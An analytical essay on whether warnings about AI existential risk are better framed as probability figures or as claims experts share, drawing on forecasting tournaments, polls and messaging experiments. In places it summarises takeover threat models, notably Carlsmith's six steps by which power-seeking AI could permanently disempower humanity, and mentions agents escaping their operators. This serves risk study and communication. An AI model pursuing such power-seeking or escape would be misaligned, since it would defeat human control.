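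The forum member 1a3orn found that question just as unclear. It could mean a United Nations treaty, American regulation or the private decisions of twenty people at AI companies, and several partial measures might work better than any single one. Another commenter thought it would be crazy to discuss an AI takeover without estimating its probability, though he found estimates most useful when they assume a particular precaution.

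A third participant says he avoids putting numbers in his own posts because when he includes one, about half of the comments discuss the number and ignore the argument. If he is right, a writer who opens with a figure such as 10% should expect readers to debate whether that figure is correct.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the figures even when the event is clearly defined. They argue that a government must be able to justify its policies to those they burden, such as companies that would lose the right to release their AI models openly, and that an unexplained probability can't provide that justification.

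Forecasters can sometimes justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents among drivers in the same city. But nothing in history closely resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the chance of one large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows of a comparable relationship for AI.

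The only remaining basis for a probability figure is personal judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions, often our reason for trusting a forecaster, can't show whether that forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one who always reports it and one who never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of ranking them correctly. The method penalizes each forecast by the square of its error. Answering 1% for something that doesn't happen adds a penalty of 0.0001, while answering 50% on an ordinary question always adds 0.25, as much as 2,500 of those small exaggerations.

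The conclusion that exaggerating rare risks is undetectable goes too far. Someone could collect only the second forecaster's 1% answers and count how many of the events happened. In the imagined case about 0.5% would, and a couple of thousand answers would reveal the difference. However, this would only test skill on rare events that happen often enough to count, and that skill may not carry over to predicting human extinction.

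Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under one popular rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster does best near the top of her range. But this isn't necessarily a bias. If she thinks 10%, 1% and 0.1% are equally likely to be the right figure, her correct overall estimate is their average, 3.7%.

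Philosophers and economists have long disputed whether one-off events have probabilities at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention skeptics such as John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, along with the reply that every event is unique in some way. Their work shows that forecasters can become more accurate about unique geopolitical events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, but think AI extinction is much less like anything forecasters have practiced on. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that probabilities for unprecedented events can still inform policy. Hickman disclosed that she worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

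A reader of the 2024 essay made the better point that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently call restrictions unnecessary either.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, help explain why unreliable arguments undermine tiny estimates more than moderate ones. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, the figure is right only if the argument behind it is sound. Call the argument *A*. The overall probability of the disaster *X* is then:

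P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A* sound) × P(*A* sound) + P(*X* | *A* flawed) × P(*A* flawed)

If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the second term is 0.05%, which is 500 times the expert's figure. For an estimate of 10%, with a 50% chance that the argument is flawed and the same 1% chance of disaster if it is, the formula gives 5.5%. Even this much stronger doubt about the argument doesn't halve the estimate. The 1% is another guess, and someone who put it at one in a million would get very different results.

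Good arguments sometimes fail. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

A similar calculation shows that a guess of 10% can be informative even if it could be wrong by a factor of ten. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Making the odds ten times higher or lower gives a wide range, from 1.1% to 53%. But even the low end is above both decision thresholds in the earlier worked example, 1 in 8,000 for the research program and 1 in 160 for the slowdown. An estimate can be too rough to settle how strict a law should be and still good enough to justify spending money on research.

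When Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they added that they weren't trying to stop safety advocates from using probabilities. They wanted policymakers to recognize that no validated model had produced these figures. Writers can meet much of this objection by describing a figure as someone's judgment. "Experts calculate" would be false, and even "research shows" is misleading when the figure is a median of guesses.

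Claims that experts share also need justification. A company that objects to regulation based on one expert's 10% estimate can object just as reasonably to regulation based on the shared claim that "it cannot be ruled out".

### From 2% to one in 30 million

The tournament's organizers, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, found another reason to distrust percentages. They surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw the chances of other events, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming U.S. president. They then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X", and the median was 1 in 30 million.

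The first answer is 600,000 times the second. Taken literally, respondents first thought extinction from AI was more likely than six coin tosses all landing heads, and then thought it was a third as likely as a newborn becoming president.

Karger's team changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from the result which mattered. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating the two by showing half of the participants the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and the other half more common events as odds. Unfamiliar percentages may pull answers toward the 1-to-99 range, while a list of very unlikely events may lower them. Either way, most of these graduates probably had no estimate before taking the survey.

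Switching to "1 in X" odds may affect experts less. In the personal opinion of one employee of the institute, the experts mostly had settled views, and superforecasters are more fluent with odds. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply "at some scale" to the AI researchers in their survey. Even a much smaller effect would matter. If the switch lowered researchers' answers by a factor of only a hundred, a median of 10% would become 0.1%, which would no longer justify the slowdown in the worked example.

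AI Impacts could easily test this by asking a random subset of its next sample the "1 in X" question. Until someone does, "half of AI researchers answered 10% or more when asked for a percentage" describes the result better than "half of AI researchers believe the risk is at least 10%".

### What figures tell us that words don't

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the report, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. He was startled when a State Department official said he had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

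Kent's colleagues had agreed on a claim while their probability estimates differed fourfold, and nobody noticed until he asked for numbers. Readers would interpret "loss of control is a serious possibility" in at least as wide a range of ways, since some people call a 1% chance of something terrible a serious possibility.

Defining probability terms helps less than one might expect. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people reading sentences from the panel's reports typically took the phrase to mean a probability considerably closer to 50%, even when they could consult the definitions.

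Numbers also make it easier to see exactly where people disagree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) preferred probabilities to phrases like "significant risk" partly for this reason. He split the danger into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan strategically | 65% |
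| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful, unintended ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Someone who accepts every estimate except the third, which they put at 10% instead of 40%, gets about 1.3%. The two people then know to discuss how hard it is to build safe systems.

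Carlsmith warned that the method has biases. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate, and an AI catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Readers could notice the change only because he had published a figure the year before.

Karger wants such changes tracked systematically. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares this to following inflation over time and says disagreements in complicated policy debates are much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities.

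Figures also let readers compare AI with other dangers, if the definitions match. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, compared with 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. A policymaker dividing a budget between AI and pandemics could use numbers like these if she trusted them, whereas a statement that experts are concerned about both wouldn't help her.

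A speaker's probability figure is hard to check afterward. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 1%, and humanity survives the decade. The first expert had put the chance of survival at 90% and the second at 99%, so the result favors the second by a factor of only 1.1. If the first expert had given a 70% chance of extinction, the factor would be 3.3. Hubinger's estimate will therefore be nearly impossible to assess from survival alone. The Outlook also forecasts smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and those forecasts can be checked much sooner.

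Readers misinterpret numbers as well as words. Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning the 2016 election. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who recalls that most people took this to mean Trump probably wouldn't win and were shocked when he did.

A correct figure can still be the wrong thing to know. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave much less thought to what kinds of machines would supply it. Those turned out to include laptops and game consoles. Even with an accurate p(doom), a government wouldn't know from that figure whether to guard against engineered viruses or against AI agents that escape their operators.

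### What shared claims can hide

Hubinger and a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% could both truthfully say that AI safety research deserves more priority. Someone who read only that shared claim wouldn't learn that Hubinger, who leads alignment research at a major AI company, sees a greater than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Nor would they learn that, according to Axios, he says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That information is important whether or not his estimate is sound.

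International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that AI executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Outsiders can't verify private conversations, but if he is right, a message made only of shared claims would help executives who prefer to sound relaxed.

Shared claims can also hide how unworried some experts are. A list of "experts who agree that the risk deserves attention" could include people who think it deserves very little.

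Summary figures also hide disagreement. A median of 10% doesn't show that some researchers answered 0% or 90%. A writer can fix this in either kind of summary by adding a sentence on how far opinions differ.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) shows that some people accept a shared claim because they have no figure. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety although he was not an expert and didn't know how worried he ought to be. He wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question because the stakes are so high, so asking him for his p(doom) would have missed the point.

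A more serious charge is that weak claims are used to win support for strong policies. An advocate gets the audience to agree that loss of control cannot be ruled out, then asks for a ban on advanced AI and treats anyone who opposes it as denying the first claim. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel called this kind of maneuver the *motte and bailey*, after the medieval castle whose defenders farmed the open land and retreated to the tower when attacked, as the advocate retreats to the easily defended claim.

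Citing researchers' support for more safety research as support for a slowdown would be a similar mistake. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, most respondents who wanted more safety research did not say they preferred slower progress.

A modest premise can support a drastic policy if the argument connecting them is sound and the writer spells it out. In Gowers's example, if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be about eight million. The result is the same whether the probability is 2% or 20%. We only have to believe that it is at least 0.1% and, much more doubtfully, that mathematicians could reduce it by that much.

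One commenter on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, made the related claim that 2% and 17% chances of extinction should prompt very similar policies. That seems right for research, but a slowdown that might backfire is harder to justify at 2% than at 17%.

Writers can also use figures to imply a policy without arguing for it. Another of Hanania's commenters noted that some optimistic forecasters presumably expect governments to regulate AI. If so, it would be a mistake to argue that regulation is unnecessary because forecasters aren't worried. A campaigner for regulation might quote the 10% median as the chance that everyone dies, although the question included disempowerment that people survive.

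Whether or not a message opens with a probability figure, it is safest to report experts' support for a policy separately from their agreement about the danger. Writers who think that a 10% risk, or one that "cannot be ruled out", justifies a ban should present that argument as their own.

### Is the disagreement itself a warning?

Yudkowsky and Soares would want the message to point out that experts disagree. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* argues that such wide disagreement about a machine isn't normal in a mature technical field. They think practically every Manhattan Project scientist would have said that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. But of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Hinton and Bengio warn of superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the warnings.

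Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who were still arguing about the structure of matter couldn't have built an atomic bomb. They argue that AI is different because companies "grow" their systems through training and can make them more capable without understanding how they work inside. They compare this to physicists who bicker about basic principles while setting off larger and larger explosions.

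The comparison with the Manhattan Project is uneven because the scientists would have agreed about what a thermonuclear war would do if it happened, while p(doom) includes the chance that the disaster happens at all. The probability of nuclear catastrophe is a closer comparison, and experts disagree about that too. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.074%, a ratio of about 7.4. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, a ratio of about 7.9.

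The relative disagreement about nuclear weapons, a mature technology, was almost as large as that about AI, although the gap in percentage points was more than five times wider for AI. Much of the disagreement about AI may come from uncertainty about governments, wars and human resilience, which better knowledge of AI systems wouldn't remove.

A fairer historical comparison is the technical question Edward Teller raised during the Second World War, whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues knew enough physics to calculate that it wouldn't. AI researchers can't yet settle their disputes about loss of control this way. That inability supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the field is immature, and it is better evidence than the spread of opinions because it concerns what researchers can demonstrate.

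We can't infer how dangerous AI is from the field's immaturity, though. We would expect experts to argue about a poorly understood technology whether it was about to kill everyone or reach a plateau. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the disagreement doesn't establish their book's thesis, and they advise readers to evaluate the arguments on both sides. They are right in their weaker conclusion that a lack of consensus isn't evidence that things are fine. This should mainly persuade people who were planning to wait for experts to agree before paying attention.

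A writer can say "Experts disagree widely, and none of them can yet demonstrate that a highly capable AI system would stay under control." But "Even the experts can't agree, so we are in danger" is a faulty inference, because disagreement among experts doesn't by itself show that we are in danger.

### Ten percent from 241 language models

People increasingly ask chatbots such questions, and chatbots disagree much less than experts do. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Julian Kauk of the University of Jena asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, word for word. He ran each model five times at every available reasoning setting.

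The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers to the same question had a standard deviation five times as large. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates. Estimates rose with model price, from about 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive. Loss of control was listed as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

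Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus about AI risk that humans don't have. He thinks the models' answers probably echo published human opinions, as shaped by the companies' training. Almost a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The 2024 survey's median of 10% can't be the main source, because at least half of the models came out before AI Impacts published it. The 10% median for the loss-of-control question in 2023 and well-known individual estimates such as Hinton's are more likely sources.

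Kauk acknowledges that he used only one prompt in one language, and that an answer from a language model isn't necessarily a belief. He leaves open whether more capable models are beginning to base their estimates on some knowledge of their own abilities. The higher answers from expensive models would fit that idea, but could also come from differences in their training.

A writer who checks a figure with five chatbots may get roughly 10% each time and think five sources have confirmed it, when the chatbots are more likely repeating the same few surveys and interviews. Readers can make the same mistake, so a message that opens with 10% may look better confirmed than it is, and an expert who says 0.1% or 60% may look more eccentric than the surveys suggest.

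## How audiences respond to each kind of message

A limited search found no experiment testing whether audiences respond better to a shared claim about AI risk or to a probability figure, though one may exist. Researchers have asked how many people already accept particular shared claims, whether extinction warnings make people more concerned, and what happens in other fields when scientists announce how far they agree.

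### One sentence, several audiences

Several surveys have shown members of the public the exact wording of the May 2023 extinction statement, which calls for treating AI risk as a global priority. Three days after the statement was published, the research organization Rethink Priorities began polling US adults through the online panel Prolific. It adjusted the 2,407 usable answers to match the adult population and estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral.

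The poll also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. Like AI researchers, most of the public agreed with a shared claim but gave very different probabilities.

I wouldn't read much into the probabilities themselves. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities had asked about extinction with verbal answer options, and an estimated 66% of adults chose "not at all likely". Few people would describe a 15% chance of extinction that way. The two questions may have differed in other ways, such as the period they covered, but a gap this wide suggests that many people had no settled estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates also suggests this, because their answers changed greatly with the format and examples.

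Other surveys used the same sentence, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* collects several of the results:

| Audience | Date | Agreed with the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2,407 US adults | June 2023 | 59% |
| 1,001 US voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at a Harvard book talk, before it began | March 2026 | 93% |

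The first two results may be closer than they look. Among people who took a side in the June poll, 69% agreed, so the 11-point gap could come from the answer options. The 93% figure comes from people who chose to attend a talk on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it is weak evidence about anyone else.

In Rethink Priorities' later study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who disagreed said that other priorities matter more, which was the most common reason. Many of them named climate change. Like Yann LeCun, these people objected to the statement's ranking of AI risk. Rethink Priorities also warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies, and that some who rejected it might still support particular measures against AI risk.

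News coverage of the statement seems to have had little effect on everyday worry. Rethink Priorities asked people in mid-April and early June how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. The share answering "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% means no difference. Other events in those weeks could have pushed worry up or down, and a question about daily life may miss a change in views about extinction.

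### Claims the public already accepts

In September 2026, about eight in ten US adults told the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Majorities of both parties agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Most Americans would therefore already agree with the message "experts agree AI should stay under human control," and at most would learn from it that experts share their view.

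The poll was about what the government should do, so it doesn't show how likely people think loss of control is. People who aren't worried about flying still want air traffic controllers to prevent collisions. But the public also seems to accept that loss of control is possible. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The message "Loss of control cannot be ruled out" would therefore not be new to many of them either.

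More specific claims are more likely to be new to readers. Many may not know that AI systems lack quantified safety assurances, or that researchers support more safety research. These polls don't measure how many people know either fact, so we can only guess how much such a message would teach them.

Agreement is also a poor guide to priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to call protecting workers highly important as keeping AI under human control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters who had to choose between the two worries leaned toward economic disruption. To move AI risk up the public's list of priorities, a campaign needs people to care about it more than about some other issue, and raising agreement above 80% would do little to achieve that.

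The public and the researchers differ on the pace of AI. The AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right, and 8% think it is too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February, before the summer's incidents. The two results can't show whether opinion changed, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while the three AP-NORC answers cover almost all respondents.

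The researchers supported safety research much more than they supported slowing down AI development, so anyone testing a message about their support for safety research should check whether readers take it as support for a slowdown.

### Warnings about extinction

The Harvard talk in March 2026 presented its audience with much more argument than a poll question or a headline does. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after. About 180 people came, 129 took the first survey, and 113 took the second. The organizers could match the before and after responses of 89 people.

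The median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
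|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their views most, as we'd expect if the arguments were new to them. The change in the experts' row amounts to two people changing their minds.

Agreement with the extinction statement started at 93%, which left little room to rise, and reached 96%. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. Before the talk, 43% of the audience put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% of the audience must have agreed with the statement while putting the risk that low.

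We can't attribute these changes to the talk with much confidence, partly because there was no control group. People who have just listened to an author for an hour may feel pressure to be convinced, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left early because they were unimpressed. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper. The event is decent evidence that an hour of discussion can change interested newcomers' views, but it provides no evidence on whether opening with a figure works better than opening with a shared claim.

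Randomized experiments avoid most of these problems. The largest such study on AI risk is probably *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with opening sentences on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

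Headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase of 0.31 points was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is causing now, such as bias and misinformation, as some critics of extinction warnings claim. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but the third found a slight increase. All groups rated the immediate harms as more likely than the existential ones. Writers therefore needn't avoid mentioning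 extinction for fear of distracting the public from bias. The critics also worried about distracting politicians and funders, and a survey of the public can't settle whether that happens.

A smaller experiment tested the effect of a warning's emotional tone. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, for which she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article dwelt on the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

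The articles had more similar effects on policy views. All three raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the government regulates drugs, and the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. The hopeful article had the highest average, which an automatic summary posted under the write-up of the study presented as a finding that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation". Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article.

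Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which matters for anyone thinking of opening with a 10% chance of extinction. A message can make people more worried and less trusting at the same time. But Johanna used only one article per tone, so some other feature of the text could explain the difference, and she urges caution about the results. With about 300 people in each group, the study was also unlikely to detect differences smaller than about 0.23 standard deviations.

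Field ran a similar experiment on AI experts, randomly giving each of them one of four readings: Stuart Russell on alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that avoided AGI and existential risk. With 111 respondents, or about 28 per reading, only a very large difference, around three quarters of a standard deviation, would have shown up reliably.

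### Why one study found that extinction messages fail

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", which seems to contradict the experiments. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest overall. Jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well.

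The method explains much of the apparent conflict. Respondents saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each, a technique called *maximum difference scaling*. It ranks messages well because people can't rate everything highly, but some message has to come last even if all 18 would make people more willing to act. The study also had no control group and didn't measure respondents' views before or after. So extinction headlines can raise concern, as Hoes and Gilardi report, even if people find messages about jobs more compelling, as Trippenbach and colleagues report.

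The study also found that, for jobs and children, messages that described a risk did better than messages that appealed to consensus. This is the closest thing to a test of whether describing danger works better than citing agreement, but it doesn't show that "10% chance of extinction" would do better than "most researchers want more safety research". An appeal to consensus can refer to voters or parents as well as scientists, and a description of a risk needn't include a probability.

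Each theme had three messages, so one poor message could also lower the whole theme's average. A message in the voice of a disillusioned chatbot user lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero, the middle of the scale.

Trippenbach and colleagues want public mobilization, and they make a reasonable case that AI has to matter to people before politicians will act. They think extinction messages are weak partly because people avoid thinking about death and have no personal experience to relate the danger to, though they acknowledge inferring this from research on other subjects. Their search data are suggestive, since searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level when the 2023 statement came out, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news broke of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

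A message about what experts think of AI catastrophe has to stay on that subject even if others are more popular, whereas someone who wants voters to call their representative might reasonably talk about children or jobs.

### Two results from other fields

Climate researchers have tested shared claims for years. The best-studied kind is the *consensus message*, which tells people how many scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment with 10,527 people from online convenience samples. A classic message told people that climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is real. An updated message added that they also agree it is a crisis.

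The classic message reduced misperceptions by 0.47 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.52. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message was more accurate than about 68% of people who hadn't. The message changed worry and beliefs about climate change by only about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. Adding the word "crisis" made no useful difference.

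Messages that state how many scientists agree have a large effect on readers' estimates of that agreement, partly because surveys then ask for the number the message just gave. They have less effect on what readers themselves think and feel. A message about AI researchers would probably follow a similar pattern, mostly changing what readers know about researchers' views.

The failure of "crisis" to add anything is a weak argument against escalating a shared claim. If readers accept that about 70% of AI researchers want more safety research, calling the situation an emergency may gain nothing and will lose some of the researchers. The comparison has limits, though:

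- Almost all climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet, so learning this raises most readers' estimates of the agreement. A reader who assumed that 90% of AI researchers want more safety research would lower her estimate after seeing the real figure.
- People had heard about climate change for decades and many had firm views, while opinion on AI may be easier to move, in either direction.
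- "Crisis" is a strong word, not a probability, so the experiment can't tell us what a figure would have done.

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 participants, on whether admitting uncertainty about a fact damages trust. The facts concerned subjects such as global warming and immigration, and one experiment ran on the BBC News website. Some people saw a number with a range around it, and others saw the number with a statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

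This suggests that a writer who gives a median of 10% could add that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25% without losing much trust. A vague "but experts disagree" might lose more. But the numbers in those experiments described facts that are measurable in principle, and the ranges reflected imperfect measurement, whereas the spread of researchers' answers about extinction reflects disagreement about the future. Readers might reasonably accept that an economist is unsure of last year's migration by some thousands, but not that AI researchers are unsure whether everyone will die.

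### The missing experiment

The experiment that would answer the question isn't difficult to design. It needs four groups, or *arms*, and random assignment. The texts could read like this:

| Arm | Text |
|---|---|
| Shared claim | In a 2024 survey, 72% of the AI researchers who answered wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, which range from biased software to human extinction. |
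| Figure | In a 2024 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10% or more. |
| Both | Both sentences, in random order. |
| Control | In a 2024 survey, AI researchers answered questions about how they expect their field to develop. |

The first text mentions extinction because the text with the figure might otherwise have a stronger effect just from containing that frightening word. The control group reads something about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read nothing, so a comparison with it alone can't separate the effect of a warning from the effect of being reminded about AI. All the texts name the same survey, so that any difference in trust comes from what the researchers said.

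After reading, everyone would answer questions on four outcomes.

*Perceived seriousness* should include a verbal scale, such as Johanna's seven points from "extremely low" to "extremely high", because the percentages that members of the public give are unstable. If the researchers also want a number, they could ask half of each arm for a percentage and half for "1 in X" odds. They shouldn't use a percentage as the main measure, since people in the figure arm have just read "10%" and may repeat it.

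Measuring trust requires separate questions about the message and about AI researchers, because readers may doubt a 10% estimate without thinking less of the people who gave it, or the reverse.

*Policy support* questions should cover measures of different strength, such as more money for safety research, a licensing agency, and a six-month pause on the most capable systems. Each question should state a drawback of the measure, so that people aren't just approving of safety. One of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments let participants sign a petition, and signing is better evidence of support than saying that one would sign.

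*Accurate knowledge of the disagreement* is the outcome that message tests most often omit. The survey could ask what share of the responding researchers put the risk at 10% or more (about half), what share put it at 1% or less (about a quarter), and what share want more safety research (72%). It should also ask whether the researchers mostly agree about how likely catastrophe is. Each message contains one of these answers, so the best test is to ask about the others. People who read only the 10% figure may conclude that researchers agree on it, while people who read only the shared claim about safety research may conclude that all researchers think the danger is small, or may remember "72%" as the chance of extinction.

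For the sample size, the conventional calculation compares two arms and asks how many people would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people per arm is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

| Smallest difference to detect | People per arm | Total for four arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 25,120 |
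| 0.1 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,572 |

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small, about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question where opinion is evenly split. For example, support for a licensing agency might be 50% after one message and 55% after the other. This is about the smallest gap that would give a writer a reason to prefer one opening over the other. An experiment with 6,280 people is realistic, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 across three experiments.

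But a difference of 0.1 standard deviations may be too much to expect for policy support. In the climate experiment, the effects on beliefs and worry were around that size or smaller even compared with no message, and two messages will usually differ from each other by less than either differs from no message. A sample of 6,280 would probably be enough to show which opening readers learn more from. If the estimated difference in policy support were zero, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 0.07 standard deviations in each direction, so the right conclusion would be that any difference is small.

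Testing four outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. One remedy is to name a single main outcome in advance. Another is to test each outcome at a quarter of the 5% significance threshold, which raises the required sample to about 2,230 people per arm, or 8,920 in total.

The four arms cover every combination of the shared claim and the figure, each present or absent. If neither sentence changes the other's effect, researchers can estimate the effect of the shared claim by comparing everyone who saw it with everyone who didn't. With 3,140 people on each side, they could detect an effect of about 0.07. Testing whether the sentences do change each other's effects takes more people. Suppose the figure raises concern by 0.2 on its own but only by 0.1 alongside the shared claim. Detecting that 0.1 gap would take about 3,140 people per arm, twice as many as the basic comparison. Detecting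 an equally large gap between Democrats' and Republicans' responses to the same message would take four times as many as the basic comparison, if the sample were split evenly between the parties.

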